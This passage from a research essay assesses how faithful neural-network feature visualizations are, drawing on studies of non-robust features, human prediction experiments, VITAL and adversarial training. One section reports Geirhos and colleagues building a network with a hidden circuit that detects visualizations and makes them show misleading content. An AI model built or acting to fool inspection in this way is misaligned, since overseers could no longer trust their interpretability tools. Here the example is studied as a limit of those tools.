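Neuroscientists face a similar confusion when they use brain scans and image generators to reconstruct what a person saw. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested for it by limiting how much brain data reached the generator. One method, BrainDiffuser, normally uses about 14,000 measurements from visual areas of the brain. With just 50 numbers derived from them, it kept between 75% and 100% of its performance, depending on the measure of similarity. Mayo and colleagues attribute many of the details in such pictures to the generator's prior, and recommend that researchers also report results with random noise in place of brain data. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, notes that researchers have obtained convincing images even from randomized brain data, by generating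 many and selecting the best. Zhang and colleagues propose a measure of how much a reconstruction depends on the brain signal, but have not yet validated it. *Neurons++* (2026) tests this dependence more directly, by disabling or amplifying the signal from particular brain regions to see how the picture changes. Researchers who reconstruct a seen image can also compare the result with the original. An artificial neuron has no such original, but experiments on it are far easier, since anyone with the network can edit a picture and measure the activation again.

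## Whether weakly regularized pictures are more faithful

Someone who distrusts learned priors can return to weak regularization and accept stranger pictures, assuming that what the pictures show comes from the network. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what weak regularization removes and whether people learn more about a neuron from the resulting pictures.

### What the simple constraints remove

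Weak regularization is also a prior, because blurring, shifting and rotating an image favor some pictures over others. It mainly removes high-frequency noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks use some of what looks like noise. They cited the 2017 article among the approaches that "actually hide features that are 'meaningful' and predictive to standard models".

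Their argument depends on how they define a useful but non-robust feature. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number. In a task with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst possible small change to each image. If the average is positive on the original images but not after those changes, the feature is useful but non-robust. An example might be a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, but that a few invisible changes can reverse.

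To find out whether such features matter for ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each training photograph imperceptibly until a standard classifier put it in a chosen wrong class, then labeled it with that class. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabeled. They trained a new classifier on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

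In the strictest version, every class had its own fixed wrong label, so anything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still got 43.7% of the test photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing. With randomly chosen labels it got 63.3%, though visible features that leaked through may account for a little of that. Ordinary training gave 95.3%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images and describes these features as noise-like patterns that people generally cannot recognize.

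*Feature Visualization* already gives the usual reply, describing the high-frequency patterns as ways to activate neurons "that don't occur in real life". If so, someone studying how a network handles photographs loses nothing by removing them. The CIFAR-10 result is evidence against that description as a general claim, because the new classifier could succeed only if the patterns also occur in ordinary photographs.

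But the result does not show that most of the noise in an unregularized picture is useful in this way. Ilyas and colleagues allowed only small changes to each photograph, whereas activation maximization can amplify a pattern far beyond its strength in any photograph. They also studied whole classifiers rather than hidden neurons, and they acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a classifier learns nothing useful. Weak regularization probably removes some patterns that matter for photographs along with many that don't.

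What remains in the picture can still be faithful, since the neuron responds to it, though it is incomplete. Weak regularization adds less to the picture than a generator does, but it too can hide some of what the neuron responds to.

### What people learn from the pictures

Two experiments compared pictures from the 2017 method with dataset examples, which are at the strong end of the article's range of regularization. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) asked people to predict the activation of channels in Inception-V1, the network that the 2017 article used. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly.

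In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment with 23 participants, both experts and laypeople again did better with photographs. Participants did better with photographs even when they saw only one reference image, choosing correctly 73% of the time compared with about 65% for synthetic images.

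Photographs have an advantage here because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that an explanation should show how a network treats natural images. But the test also measures only how well participants predict which image activates a unit, and they can often do this by relying on something that merely correlates with what the unit detects. In the 2017 baseball example, a participant who mistook a stripe detector for a baseball detector would still pick the baseball in the next pair.

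The same group addressed this in a second study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They started with a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different place. Each square was filled with the average color of the pixels beneath it. One square lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other left it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If optimized pictures separate causes from correlates, as *Feature Visualization* claims, they should help people see which part of the photograph causes the activation.

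The study recruited 323 people online. Each saw one type of reference, or none:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures | 67–68% |
| Photographs, alone, blurred or mixed with synthetic pictures | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The blurred photographs, which left only the most important patch sharp, did not help more than the others. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, was right 63% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that synthetic pictures give a better causal understanding than photographs.

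This is direct evidence against the practical value of the 2017 claim, though the test is coarse. The square had a fixed size, so it could not cover the stitching without also covering the ball, and a viewer who confused the two would often have chosen correctly anyway. Scores with the different references were within a few points of each other and only about seven points above scores with no references, so a modest advantage for either kind would also be hard to detect.

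Neither study tested a generator. If realism generally misled viewers, the effect should be easiest to see with real photographs, and neither study found it. But nine photographs of the object that most activates a neuron usually have different backgrounds, which helps a viewer discount the backgrounds. A generator may draw the same background every time, as the 2016 method did with its cardoons. It may also fail to draw something that a photograph would show. The results therefore weaken the case for weak regularization but don't establish that a generator's pictures are faithful.

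### How the network processes the pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked inside the network instead. They first showed that someone could build a network whose feature visualizations are misleading. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 containing a classifier that distinguished photographs from feature visualizations with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passed on one signal for photographs and another for visualizations. A neuron could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a donut or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

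Ordinary networks contain no such circuit. But the trick works because the pictures are so unlike photographs, and the same difference could matter in a network that nobody has tampered with. To check, Geirhos and colleagues made visualizations for output neurons of an unmodified Inception-V1, where the right answer is known: the "cat" neuron should respond to cats. At every layer they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced. They compared three kinds of pairs:

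- two photographs of the same class
- two photographs of different classes
- a photograph of a class and a visualization of that class's neuron

On a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, the visualizations scored near 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. In those layers, the network's activations for a picture made for the "cat" neuron were about as similar to its activations for photographs of cats as its activations for photographs of airplanes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

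The researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, because any unusual image might cause unusual activations. In one collection, which contained only objects outside ImageNet's classes, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than the visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change in the type of photograph is therefore not enough to explain the result.

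The finding supports a drawback that the 2017 article named, that weakly regularized pictures are "less connected to real use". It does not show that they are unfaithful in the sense used here, since a neuron can respond to everything in a picture even when the picture activates it through an unusual path in the network. The check also cannot settle which kind of prior is better, because it can expose pictures that are remote from natural images but cannot detect content that a prior has added. Dataset examples pass it by definition, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that a realistic picture of cows on grass would pass even if the neuron responded only to the grass.

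### What the theorem assumes

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from such pictures. Let f(x) be a neuron's activation on image x, with pixel values and activations both scaled between 0 and 1. A viewer receives the image with the lowest activation, the image with the highest, and the two activations, f_min and f_max. The viewer may use any rule to predict f(x) for other images.

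One rule is to guess the midpoint every time. Its error is never more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

The theorem states that no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For every rule and every function f, another function has the same two images and the same two activations, and the rule's largest error on that function is at least this big. This is true even if the viewer knows that f is a neural network, is monotonic, or is made of linear pieces. A second theorem shows that the viewer cannot even be certain whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

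Two neurons can have the same most and least activating images but respond very differently to other images. One might respond weakly to everything except images very close to the most activating one, while the other responds strongly to everything except images very close to the least activating one. A viewer who saw only the two extreme images could not tell these neurons apart. Exact prediction from those images is guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line with one input.

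This is a worst-case result, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces neurons that would mislead a viewer. They see no contradiction with the 82% accuracy in the earlier experiment, since people's guesses can fit the particular neurons they are shown. More importantly for the choice of prior, the theorem does not depend on how realistic the pictures are. Geirhos and colleagues say it extends to dataset examples, and the same reasoning applies to the best picture a generator can draw. The theorem is a reason to test any interpretation on further images, whatever method produced the picture.

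### VITAL and the statistics of real images

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tried to make pictures clearer without an outside image model. They rejected generators for the reason given in 2017. Their method changes the picture until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than maximizing an activation.

For a class picture, the references are 50 randomly chosen photographs of the class. In each channel, the method sorts each reference's activations and averages the sorted lists. It also sorts the picture's activations, pairs them with the averages by rank, and reduces the squared differences. This discourages the repeated eyes and snouts found in many older pictures, since real photographs rarely activate a channel in so many places.

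The benchmark used three pictures per ImageNet class. It measured how often ResNet50, the network under study, assigned a picture to the intended class, and how often CLIP's top prediction was that class. The Fourier-based method comes from the 2017 article, though with different settings. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses feature statistics.

| Pictures | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
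| Fourier-based | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

The 21.3% counts against the assumption that a weakly regularized picture must at least represent its target well, although a picture can excite the intended neuron strongly and still excite another one more. The 99.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because VITAL matches the distributions in ResNet50's last block, and the output neurons receive only the average of each channel in that block. ResNet50 will almost inevitably classify a picture correctly if it matches those distributions well.

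CLIP is a separate model, so its results are better evidence that the pictures are recognizable. A study with 58 participants also provides better evidence. They rated how well pictures fitted a class name, rated how well pictures of inner neurons matched photographs that activate those neurons, and described other pictures in their own words. VITAL did best in all three parts, though the second gave it some advantage because it builds its pictures from such photographs.

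Görgün and colleagues ran another study with 42 people, following the protocol of Zimmermann and colleagues. For inner neurons, participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Fourier-based pictures. These scores are far above the 67–68% in the original experiment, so the questions were probably easier. They also covered only nine inner neurons.

All this shows that VITAL's pictures are easier to understand, but not that they avoid the 2017 worry. VITAL has one advantage over a generator, because it matches only what the network under study represents and so does not import details from another model. But a network represents many things that a particular neuron ignores. In the lawn mower example, VITAL will also match any channels that respond to grass, and so draw grass even if the "lawn mower" neuron ignores it.

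The problem is worse for class pictures, because VITAL's loss depends on earlier layers and on photographs with the right label, but not on the output neuron. If that neuron's weights were changed so that it no longer responded to fur, VITAL would still produce the same furry animal.

Görgün and colleagues recognize that matching activations can bring in irrelevant backgrounds. For inner neurons, they therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the neuron under study. They calculate the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the neuron's activation backward through the network. This addresses the problem to the extent that the scores are accurate.

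They leave the weighting out of their standard class pictures, including those in the benchmark. When they tried it on "agaric", a type of mushroom, the picture kept only the cap and the color of the spore print. They describe the choice as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning. This is close to the 2017 trade-off, which the method was designed to avoid.

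Their tests of the reference set support the same conclusion. When they added 20 images from outside the class, ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of the pictures to the intended class, but CLIP's score fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The references had changed what the pictures showed, but ResNet50's classifications didn't reflect the change. Using photographs from the test set instead of the training set lowered the CLIP score less, to 61.6%. Neither test isolates a correlate such as grass. To do that, the researchers could have replaced the mowers on grass with mowers in garages and checked whether the grass disappeared with and without relevance weighting.

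### Changing the network instead of the picture

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to a network that relies on non-robust features. Their remedy is to train the network differently. In adversarial training, an algorithm looks for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the changed image. This makes features that a small change can reverse much less useful to the network.

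Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, describe adversarial robustness as a prior on the features that a network learns, and report that researchers can visualize these features directly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) links the high-frequency patterns in unregularized pictures to a lack of robustness, and notes that these patterns are less common in adversarially trained networks. In robust networks, a picture can be recognizable without a strong image prior, so realism and faithfulness need not always conflict.

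The pictures are still not realistic. When Geirhos and colleagues applied their detector to an adversarially trained ResNet50, it distinguished visualizations from photographs with 99.19% accuracy, although they had trained it on pictures from an ordinary Inception-V1. Visualizations and photographs did produce more similar activations in this network than in an ordinary one, and some neurons were activated slightly more strongly by a photograph than by the visualization.

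The recognizability of images from adversarially trained networks also has limits. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that kept an output neuron's activation roughly constant while differing as much as possible from a reference image at a chosen layer. They compared an ordinary ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one, and asked 25 people to classify the results. When the differences were in the pixels, images from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognize than those from the ordinary one. This advantage shrank when the differences were in deep layers, because the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognize and the ordinary network's became easier. They produced all their images with the generator of Dosovitskiy and Brox, so the experiment does not show what plain activation maximization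 would have found.

Adversarial training also changes the network being explained. A clear picture from a robust network is evidence about that network, but neurons in an ordinary network with the same architecture may respond to different things, including fragile patterns that the robust network has learned not to respond to.
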